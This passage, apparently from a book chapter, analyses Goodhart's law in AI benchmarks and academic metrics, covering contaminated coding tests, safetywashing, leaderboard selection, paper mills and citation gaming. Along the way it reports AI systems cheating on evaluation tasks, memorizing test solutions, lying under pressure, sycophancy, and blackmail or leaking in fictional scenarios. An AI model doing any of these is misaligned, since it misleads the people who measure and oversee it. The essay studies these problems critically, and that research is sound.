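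If correct solutions always failed those 82 tasks, the highest score a system could earn by programming well would be about 84%. The true limit is uncertain, because a correct solution might pass a faulty test by luck and the tasks outside the audit may also have faults. But the best score was already close to 84%. When systems scored 20%, the same faults had little effect on comparisons between them.

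OpenAI also found *contamination*, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions during training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions from memory. Contamination is a separate problem from faulty tests, which would mislead people even if no model had seen them. Contamination can raise scores at any level of performance, even on sound tasks, and removing it would require new tasks rather than corrected tests.

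Near the maximum score, the two problems combine. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not clearly specified in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. The model resembles a detector that scores above 96%, because it passed by using information a good programmer would have no reason to have. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's overall score.

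### The replacement and its faults

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found much less contamination. It retracted that recommendation in its July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

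Some tests were too strict and rejected good solutions, which lowered scores, while others checked too little and raised scores by passing incomplete ones. The engineers considered checking too little the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the figure from the agent review was 4.1%. Apart from those tasks, 23 to 25% had faults that could make a good solution fail, which suggests a ceiling of about 75 to 77%. The best score was above that. A model may have remembered some solutions, but it may also have guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code, as a careful programmer sometimes can.

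### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI and funded by OpenAI. Epoch once estimated, from a second review of a random sample, that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, it reported on its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

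The two estimates may count different things as errors. But errors in an answer key are also hard to notice while every system fails, because people expect a system's answer to a very hard problem to be marked wrong. When strong systems keep giving the same "wrong" answer, people have a reason to check the key.

Contamination is a concern here too, because OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in two runs, and that five of these were among the 20 problems OpenAI had never seen. The model solved 25% of the unseen problems and 11% of the others. This is weak evidence because there are so few problems, but it gives no sign that access helped.

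### How well the corrections worked

In both cases people who relied on a benchmark found its faults and then corrected it or stopped using it. The slowdown near the ceiling was a warning, since it led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. The faults may also have had little effect on which systems people chose. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing blog's account, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact, so the errors mainly distorted the measured level of performance. That still matters, because OpenAI uses such scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

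Audits of this kind find some faults more easily than others. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it would have missed most tests that were too easy to pass. People also don't always adopt corrections. Volkov and colleagues report that most researchers still use ImageNet's 2012 labels, although others have repeatedly pointed out faults in them. Citation counts have no maximum score at which progress would visibly stall, and no answer key to check.

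## Raising the measure without serving the aim: the causal variant

In the causal variant, the proxy and the aim are correlated, but people raise the proxy in a way that has no effect on the aim. This can happen even when scores are ordinary and chance plays no part. Useful papers tend to attract citations, so a university that wants to find its most useful research could reasonably start with its most cited papers. If it then tells researchers to get more citations, some will move to fashionable topics, which brings citations without making their work more useful.

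### Three causal structures

What happens when people act on a proxy depends on why it was correlated with the aim in the first place.

Sometimes progress toward the aim raises the measure. Good research attracts readers, some of whom cite it, so improving the research will raise its citation count, but raising the count by other means doesn't improve the research. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways to raise a measure without advancing the aim. Someone can change the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades, or act on an intermediate step, as when a press office finds more readers for a paper. Neither method has to harm the research, but either makes the citation count a weaker guide to its quality.

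In other cases a third factor affects both the measure and the aim. Gao and colleagues give the example of how informative a language model's answers are. More informative answers tend to be better and also longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. Making the answers more informative would make them both longer and better.

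A proxy may become less useful even when an intervention raises both the proxy and the goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, students take two tests whose scores are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests than others. A teacher who trains everyone in test-taking raises both scores, but the scores will probably be less correlated afterwards because students will differ less in that skill.

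A proxy and its aim often share only some of their causes. A paper's citations depend on its quality and on how many people work in its field. As long as people only choose among existing papers, field size acts like extra noise, and the result is the regressional variant. But a researcher can also move to a larger field. If improving a paper takes a year and brings ten more citations, while changing fields takes a month and brings twenty, a researcher who cares about the count will change fields.

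So a correlation that is safe to use for selection can be unsafe as a guide to action. Manheim and Garrabrant add that this can happen even when nobody misunderstands the original relationship. A builder with a correct model of wind speeds can still go wrong by putting up so many windmills that they slow the wind.

### A length cue in the invented field

Suppose that in 300 of the invented field's 1,000 transcripts, length gives the lie away. Perhaps the people who built the test set obtained some of the lies by giving an AI system elaborate instructions, and it replied at length. A detector that judges only the content scores 80% on all the transcripts. A researcher then trains a new version that also picks up on length. It scores 95% on the 300 transcripts and 80% on the other 700, so its overall score is

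0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80% = 84.5%

If somebody edits the 300 transcripts so that lies and honest replies are equally long, the score returns to 80%, assuming the detector goes back to using content. If it keeps relying on length, it could score below 80%.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Training favours any feature that predicts the labels, including a *shortcut cue*, which lets a system get the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. The researcher may believe that the new version understands deception better.

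Testing on fresh transcripts would reveal a lucky score, but not the problem with this one. If the field collected another 1,000 transcripts in the same way, the detector would score about 84.5% again, and a larger test set would only make that figure more precise. A rival that had become better at judging content, and scored 83% with or without the cue, would rank below it, and other laboratories would then probably build on the wrong method.

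Whether length is a shortcut also depends on where people want to use the detector. If deployed systems do write longer replies when they lie, the extra 4.5 points are a real gain. To find out, researchers would have to compare lies and honest replies of similar length, both on the test set and in deployment, and they would only do that if somebody suspected that length played a role.

### Paying Australian universities for papers

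In the mid-1990s, Australia began distributing some research funds to universities by a formula that included their number of publications, research income, and graduate student numbers or completion rates. *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it. More research usually leads to more papers, but researchers can also get more papers out of the same research by dividing up their results or publishing work they would otherwise have set aside.

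*Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reported that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles, had risen by 25% in a decade. But Australia had fallen from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993 in a ranking of 11 developed countries by citation impact, and was still falling further behind ninth place. Butler concluded that the driving force behind the increase in share appeared to be a culture of evaluation that tied funding to publication counts, with little attention to quality.

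Butler also looked at where the extra papers appeared. According to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, the number of papers in the least prestigious quarter of journals doubled between 1995 and 2000, while it rose by 50% in the next quarter up and by only 20% in the top two quarters. We would expect this pattern if researchers wanted to publish more papers and chose the journals where publishing was easiest.

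Such growth can lower the average number of citations per paper without lowering the total. In a hypothetical country, researchers publish 100 papers in each quarter, and each paper receives an average of 10, 6, 3 or 1 citations, from the top quarter to the bottom. The 400 papers have 2,000 citations, or 5 each. After the same growth as in Australia, there are 590 papers with 2,570 citations, or about 4.4 each. The average paper is worse, but the country produces more papers of every kind, including the best. If its aim was to contribute as much as possible to knowledge, the policy may have worked.

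Australia fell in the ranking between 1988 and 1993, before the formula was introduced, which is a problem for Butler's explanation. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science* describes a book by Butler in which citations kept pace with publications in the 1990s but never recovered from the loss in the second half of the 1980s. A formula from the mid-1990s can't have caused that loss. A broader culture of evaluation might have, but it has no clear starting date, so the claim is hard to test.

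Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and concluded that Butler's main conclusions "are not correct". They reported that Australia's share of research output and the quality of its research both rose, so its total impact greatly increased. This goes further than the invented example, where the total rose but the average fell.

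The reanalysis started a debate. Martin (2017) compared the two conclusions in a comment in the same journal, *When social scientists disagree*, and asked why they differed. There was also a dispute about Norway's funding formula, which takes the quality of publications into account. One paper had argued that it worked better than Australia's, and *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) replied that the paper's own evidence contradicted this conclusion.

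Both sides accept that Australia's share of publications rose. The evidence that the formula lowered quality is much weaker, because a national trend doesn't show what would have happened without the formula. Comparing universities would be more informative. If papers shifted towards low-ranked journals much more at universities that paid individuals for publishing than at those that kept the money in a central budget, the payments would be a likely cause.

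### What long-term trends in publishing can prove

Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, looked for signs of Goodhart's law across science. They used a database of more than 120 million papers but concentrated on about 22 million that had a digital identifier and at least five references. Papers had become shorter on average, while their titles, abstracts, author lists and reference lists had become longer. Self-citations had increased considerably. Researchers who started in the 1950s averaged a few co-authors over 25 years, while those who started in the 1990s averaged more than 60 over a similar period.

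Fire and Guestrin reasoned that if Goodhart's law has a strong influence on academia, researchers and journals should be over-optimizing their own measures, and they took these trends as support. Each trend could raise a count without better research. If four researchers who each write one paper a year put all four names on every paper, each of them has four papers a year, but there are still only four papers. Longer reference lists have a similar effect, because every citation a paper receives is an entry in another paper's list. If the number of papers stays constant and the average list grows from 20 entries to 30, the average paper receives 50% more citations.

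But the data don't establish what caused these trends, which also have more innocent explanations. Some experiments now need larger teams, and there is more earlier work to cite. Researchers who publish more also have more of their own papers to build on, so self-citations would increase even if nobody traded citations or tried to raise a citation count.

They do show that the same count means something different in different periods. Ten papers in 2014 probably represent less work per author than ten papers in 1950, so counts will mislead a committee that uses them to compare researchers of different generations, whatever caused the change. The change may have much less effect on comparisons between people of the same age in the same field.

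Fire and Guestrin cite more direct evidence about motives, a survey by Fong and Wilhite in which most researchers disapproved of manipulating metrics but many felt pressure to take part. The surveys went to more than 110,000 people and drew about 12,000 responses, and those who replied may have felt more strongly about the subject than those who didn't.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

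In AI safety research, the third factor may be the general capability of the models. A larger model knows more and reasons better, and this may raise its score on a safety benchmark even if the safety problem is as bad as before. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely the two go together:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
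2. They combined these scores into a single capability score, using the weighted sum along which the models differed most (the first principal component). It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse order.

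Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis with 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant. They called correlations below 40% low. For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
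| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to handwritten prompts meant to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
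| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls *safetywashing*.

Their clearest example is calibration, meaning whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the sum of two terms:

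Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The refinement term is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a model is right when it states a given confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second has a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is better by more than half. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

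A model's accuracy can also improve without its honesty improving. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models under pressure to make a false statement, then asked them neutral questions to find out what they believed. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's own belief, whether or not that belief was true. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the amount of computation used in training (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%).

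The second figure may exaggerate the decline. MASK did not count an answer as a lie when the model had no consistent belief, so a weak model could score well on honesty because it knew too little to form consistent beliefs. Capability would then distort this benchmark too, but in the opposite direction. Even so, the results do not suggest that larger models were more honest.

### When capability does make systems safer

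A high correlation with capability does not prove that a safety score is misleading. A more capable model may be safer, for example because it misreads fewer instructions, and its score then rises for the right reason. The correlation could also arise because companies that can afford large models spend more on safety training. Ren and colleagues' results for base models count against that explanation, at least for TruthfulQA, where the correlation was still 69.7%. But a correlation across models can't show whether capability improved safety or only the score.

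Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability, and argue that researchers should then work on problems that scaling alone won't solve. They also point out that overall risk may still increase, because a model that makes fewer mistakes usually also knows more about weapons. An improvement due to scale counts in full if the aim is for systems to make fewer harmful mistakes, but not at all if the aim is for safety research to achieve something that scaling would not.

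Capability's contribution to a safety score is easier to see when a test measures capability separately. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models that plan tasks for robots. Between a small Llama model and one more than 100 times larger, the share of plans that a robot could carry out rose from 0.5% to 52.5%. "Safety intention", the study's measure of safety awareness, rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The study compares the overall safety rate with the product of these two measures, which rises from 0.2% to about 27%. If safety intention had stayed at 41.4%, the product would still have reached about 22%. Roughly four-fifths of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from the larger model's ability to produce a workable plan.

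Other recent tests give mixed results:

- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which is about applying human rights to people's lives, scores capability and harm separately. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 points to capability but made the harm score 0.09 points worse. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 0.61 points to capability and improved the harm score by only 0.11.
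- In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the smallest Gemma 3 model gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time and the largest 14.5%. The larger model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content anyway.
- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but that the larger Gemini 3 models were slightly less so.
- *SafeRBench* (2025) found that models became safer with size up to a point, after which they could become too eager to help.
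- *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a comparison of a small and a large model that handle both text and images. The larger one took shortcuts based on language alone in 4.7% of cases instead of 27.5%, but its rate of visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

Greater capability does not consistently make models safer or less safe. The reversal between two generations of Gemini suggests that training choices can matter as much as size.

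### Other causes of a high safety score

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that some safety benchmarks were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks for the same safety problem. One was the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

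In one analysis, they also found that benchmarks with the same answer and scoring format ranked models more similarly, and that this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of testing the same concept. A safety team could therefore see its model improve on several benchmarks because the model had learned to write answers that an AI judge scores highly.

A model can also raise some safety scores by being more suspicious of everything. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether the recorded actions of an AI agent are safe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

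F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Desai and colleagues found a related pattern in refusal tests: models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

A model may even score well because of something outside it. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect safety scores because a filter blocked every test prompt before it reached the model. The filter does protect customers who use the model through it, but a researcher can't learn from the score how the model itself responds to harmful requests.

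Wang and colleagues' data also show that correlations between a few models can be misleading. In their first seven models, those that did better on one safety measure tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In a sample of 21 models, more capable models seemed more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but the relationship was much weaker when the team expanded the sample to 40.

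A more direct way to test a safety method is to compare the same model with and without it, so that capability differs as little as possible. Ren and colleagues say that researchers in some areas already do this, but doubt that they continue once a benchmark becomes popular. Early research on how well vision models cope with corrupted images used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually returned to measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability, such as a measure of calibration error rather than the Brier score, which doesn't separate them.

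## Participants who exploit the proxy: the adversarial variant

The first three variants can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. In the adversarial variant, somebody knows that the community uses the proxy to make decisions and exploits this for their own goal. This person doesn't have to be hostile or even dishonest. A doctoral student who picks a topic because papers on it collect many citations fits the definition if the university has a different goal.

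### Misalignment and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever relies on the proxy the regulator and whoever exploits it the agent. They distinguish two kinds of cases by the source of the agent's motive. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent already has a goal that the regulator doesn't know about or isn't wary enough of. In a *cobra effect*, the regulator supplies the motive by rewarding the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

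They call their model of the first kind "Campbell's law" and write it as

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

where R stands for the regulator, A for the agent, and X for the part of the regulator's measure that has nothing to do with the regulator's goal. The agent moves first and favours options in which X and its own goal are both high.

Suppose a company in the invented field has four deception detectors, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Two would earn the company money and two would not. In each pair, one happens to score 83% on the 1,000 transcripts and the other 78%, so profit and score are unrelated. The company enters only the profitable detector that scored 83%. Reviewers who choose by score will then tend to choose what profits the company, although they never considered profit.

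For the cobra effect, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure:

G_A (after) = G_A (before) + M_R

A researcher who gets a bonus for citations keeps their earlier goals but now also wants citations. In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent raises the measure through a cause the regulator overlooked. In a *non-causal* one, the agent only selects more strongly among existing options, which makes regressional or extremal effects worse.

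The adversarial variant therefore works through the other three, and adds somebody with a reason to look for the discrepancy.

| What the participant does | Variant it works through |
|---|---|
| Tests many equal methods in private and publishes the best score | Regressional |
| Builds a method that reproduces the test set's labelling errors | Extremal |
| Trades citations with colleagues | Causal |

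### Who the adversary is when people share an aim

In a research community, the same person can be both regulator and agent. A professor may judge other people's grant applications in the morning and write one in the afternoon. Manheim and Garrabrant touch on these roles in their example of a teacher who alters grades, which they treat as causal if the teacher is the regulator but adversarial if the teacher is an agent whom somebody else regulates.

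People who share the aim can still exploit the proxy. A member of the invented field may want people to catch deceptive AI systems and also want a permanent job. These goals conflict when she discovers that her detector has been responding to transcript length. If she reports this, she has made an honest causal mistake. If she keeps quiet because the score is good, she is exploiting the proxy, even though the detector and its score are the same in both cases.

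Universities and firms also have their own goals, such as a higher ranking or more customers. Outside sellers of papers and citations may not care about research at all.

### Publishing the best of 27

Suppose a laboratory has 27 detectors, all with a true accuracy of 80%. It tests them privately on the 1,000 transcripts and publishes only the best result. If the detectors' errors are independent, the published score will be about 82.5%, of which 2.5 points are noise. The laboratory has reported the score accurately, and anyone who runs that detector on the same transcripts will reproduce it. If the detectors are so similar that any two differ on only 8% of the transcripts, the noise falls to about 1.3 points.

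In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden variants a company could have tried before its published lead is no longer convincing. In their model, a company that has tried 27 related variants needs the same lead as one that has tried 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely the related variants' scores are correlated.

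That correlation is easy to misjudge. Yang and Chen examined five versions of one model on two benchmarks, with 14,042 and 1,319 questions. Over all the questions together, the correlation between versions was about 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, and the small one is noisier, so it contributed about 91% of the chance variation in the combined score. The versions also disagreed more on the small benchmark, and the correlation between their combined scores was only 0.46. Models that answer most questions alike can therefore still give a company several fairly independent chances of a lucky score. (The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the choice of subjects in the larger benchmark, rather than of individual questions, as the source of chance.)

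They also checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one model led the next. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the company had tested nothing in private. Hidden selection among private variants could matter only in the other three, and one of those leads stops being convincing if the company tried three or more variants.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

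The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

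For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected Arena contests from January to March 2025. They identified 10 private models from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. The Arena published scores only for released models, so a company could test many models and release the one with the highest score.

Singh and colleagues tried this themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but they report it as about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

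In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators replied that the simulated gain depended on a variance that Singh's team had picked arbitrarily. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. They also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was noise.

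The difference between the two scores was probably ordinary noise, but a company that can publish the higher one gains from it. The estimate of 11 points for that gain looks about right. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high. If the total later grows to 30,000 votes, only one or two points of that error remain, but the company may already have announced its rank by then.

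The gain can be much larger when the variants differ substantially. The company then releases the model that voters like best. LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Whether it is good depends on how well the votes reflect what people need from a model. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it can't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

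The two sides also disagree about whether anyone broke a rule. Singh's team describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows. It had first defended itself by saying that it publishes only the released model's score. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this defence ignored the incentive to test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

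LMArena plans to mark a model's score as "provisional" if its developer tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had received another 2,000 votes. This would warn people about noise in the score, but it would not address models that suit the voters better than they suit other people.

### Paper mills

Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce poor or fabricated papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked for traces of these businesses in published research.

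They began with *PLOS ONE*, a journal that names the editor who accepted each paper. For each of 18,329 editors, they compared the number of accepted papers that were later retracted with the number expected by chance, given the retraction rate at the time. They did the same for papers that attracted comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems. These comparisons flagged 45 editors, who made up 0.25% of all editors and had handled 1.3% of the papers but 30.2% of the retracted ones. By these figures, the journal retracted about 6% of the papers accepted by flagged editors and 0.2% of those accepted by other editors.

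Some of this contrast is inevitable, because the researchers flagged editors partly for their retractions. The statistical test makes luck unlikely to explain most of the 45. Differences between fields are harder to rule out, and the team had enough data to check only cell biology, where the result held. An editor could also be careless, or a favourite target of dishonest authors, without colluding. But carelessness does not explain a group of editors in four countries who sent most of their own papers to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted.

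Richardson and colleagues also mapped 2,213 papers that shared images. Those with the same images tended to come from the same publishers and years, as we would expect if somebody had produced them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers.

One business, ARDA, guaranteed publication in journals listed on its website. The database Scopus later dropped a third of the listed journals it had covered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. When Scopus dropped a group of them in 2020 and 2021, ARDA replaced them on its list with others. Unlike noise in a measure, a business with customers adapts to countermeasures.

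Fraud also seems to concentrate in particular subjects. In six neighbouring areas of RNA biology, journals corrected similar shares of papers, between 1.5% and 2.5%, but retractions ranged from about 0.1% in research on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to about 4% at the peak in two other areas. The similar correction rates suggest that people reread papers in all six areas about equally often, though volunteers looking for fraud may still have searched some areas much harder than others.

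The number of suspected paper mill products doubled every 1.5 years, while the total number of publications doubled every 15 years. At those rates, suspected papers increase 16-fold in six years and all papers 1.3-fold. Richardson and colleagues accept that better detection could account for some of the trend, and even that large-scale fraud may always have existed.

### Citations after Italy's reform

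In Italy the suspected exploitation is much milder, but far more people may have taken part. After a 2010 reform, Italian scientists who wanted a professorship had to pass thresholds on two of three indicators: number of papers, number of citations and h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each.) The first thresholds were the medians of people who already held the rank the candidate wanted, and citations to one's own work counted.

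Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, reasoned that if many Italians cited themselves or traded citations with colleagues, Italian papers would get more of their citations from Italy. They measured a country's *inwardness*:

inwardness = 100 × citations from the same country / all citations

From 2000 to 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.82 percentage points, not far from the average of 1.24 for the 11 countries compared. From 2008 to 2016, it rose by 8.29 points, while the average rise was 3.98 and the next largest, Germany's, was 5.47. Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields.

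The rise began slightly before the new rules. Baccini and colleagues explain that a paper from 2010 received most of its citations later, after the rules took effect. They also considered two innocent explanations. International collaboration increases inwardness, because a paper by French and Italian authors counts as domestic for both countries, but collaboration in Italy showed no unusual increase. Researchers might also have moved into narrower specialities where they mostly cite one another. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this, but think it implausible that it happened in most fields at once and only in Italy.

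"Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation" treats a rise in Italy's inwardness, the share of citations to its research that come from within the country, as a rise in domestic citations. But inwardness would also rise if foreign researchers cited Italian work less, and the paper's argument doesn't address this possibility. Evidence about individuals is therefore important. The paper cites a study of four Italian research areas by Seeber and colleagues, which found that scientists who needed to pass the thresholds for promotion significantly increased their self-citations after 2010.

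Inwardness also allows a rough estimate of how much the practice could have raised Italy's citation count. If Italy's inwardness would otherwise have risen as much as Germany's, and the whole excess consists of extra Italian citations, the practice raised Italy's total citation count in 2016 by about 4%. Using the average of the other ten countries instead of Germany gives about 7%. In Times Higher Education, Baccini and his co-authors called the recent rise in Italy's citation impact "in essence, a mirage", which can be true only if the rise itself was about 4% to 7%.

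### Universities that rose in the rankings

International university rankings also depend partly on publication and citation counts. Meho (2025), in *Gaming the Metrics?*, began with the 1,000 universities that published the most papers in 2023 and 2024. In 98 of them, output had grown by more than 140% in five years, compared with 28% worldwide. Meho then looked for universities that led a much smaller share of their papers than before, judging by first and corresponding authorship (the corresponding author deals with the journal). Sixteen stood out, and a second database added two more. Nine of the 18 are in Saudi Arabia, seven in India, and one each in Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates.

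The output of these 18 universities grew by 220% to 965%, much faster than their countries' output, so a national research boom can't be the full explanation. Growth alone can't explain the fall in leadership either, because the share of papers with a first author from the university fell by only 2% on average in the other 82 fast-growing universities. The 18 also had more retractions, more self-citations and more papers in journals that the databases had dropped. These signs are more informative than the authorship figures, because Meho used the authorship figures to pick the universities.

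A university's share of papers with its own first author can fall even as the number of such papers grows. If a university goes from 1,000 papers, with its own first author on 55%, to 5,000 papers, with its own first author on 35%, it leads 1,750 papers instead of 550. Joining large international projects would also lower the share. Meho acknowledges that some of the trends may reflect legitimate efforts to build up research, and none of the indicators measures what the universities intended. Meho works at the American University of Beirut, one of the study's benchmarks, and another Lebanese university is among the 18.

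### Automated researchers

An automated researcher is a trained AI system that participates in the research community by proposing, running and reporting experiments, usually guided by a score. In the cobra formula, a person who gets a bonus for citations keeps their earlier goals, which usually include some wish to find things out. A system trained only on a score may have no comparable goals. It can fit the adversarial variant whether or not it has intentions, because it searches for whatever raises the score.

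An automated researcher can also search faster. If it tries 10,000 equally good detectors on the invented field's transcripts and picks the highest scorer, it will gain almost 5 points from noise alone. The usual safeguard is to test the final method on items the system never had access to. New transcripts from the same source would still contain any length cue, so researchers would also have to hold out other kinds of deception.

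Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic make an optimistic claim in the title of an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Such a claim is only as strong as the tests that did not guide the automated researchers. Improvement on the score that did guide them would, by itself, be compatible with any of the four variants.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a system can do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

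The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators leave those three attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below one half, so only that method would put these tasks beyond the model's time horizon. METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest. Which one to use depends on what the number is for, so more test tasks would not settle the question. Someone deciding how much work to delegate to the model should count cheating as failure, but a high score obtained by cheating may still indicate considerable ability.

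### How much bad faith a field needs

Without any cheating, a field's methods can get worse, as they did in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, and its scores can become misleading. Suppose 40 laboratories in the invented field each enter one detector, all with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors. The top score will be about 82.7%. If one laboratory privately tests 27 detectors and enters the one that scores highest, the top score becomes only slightly more misleading, rising to about 83.0%. But that laboratory's chance of getting the credit for the top score rises much more, from 1 in 40 to 27 in 66, or 41%.

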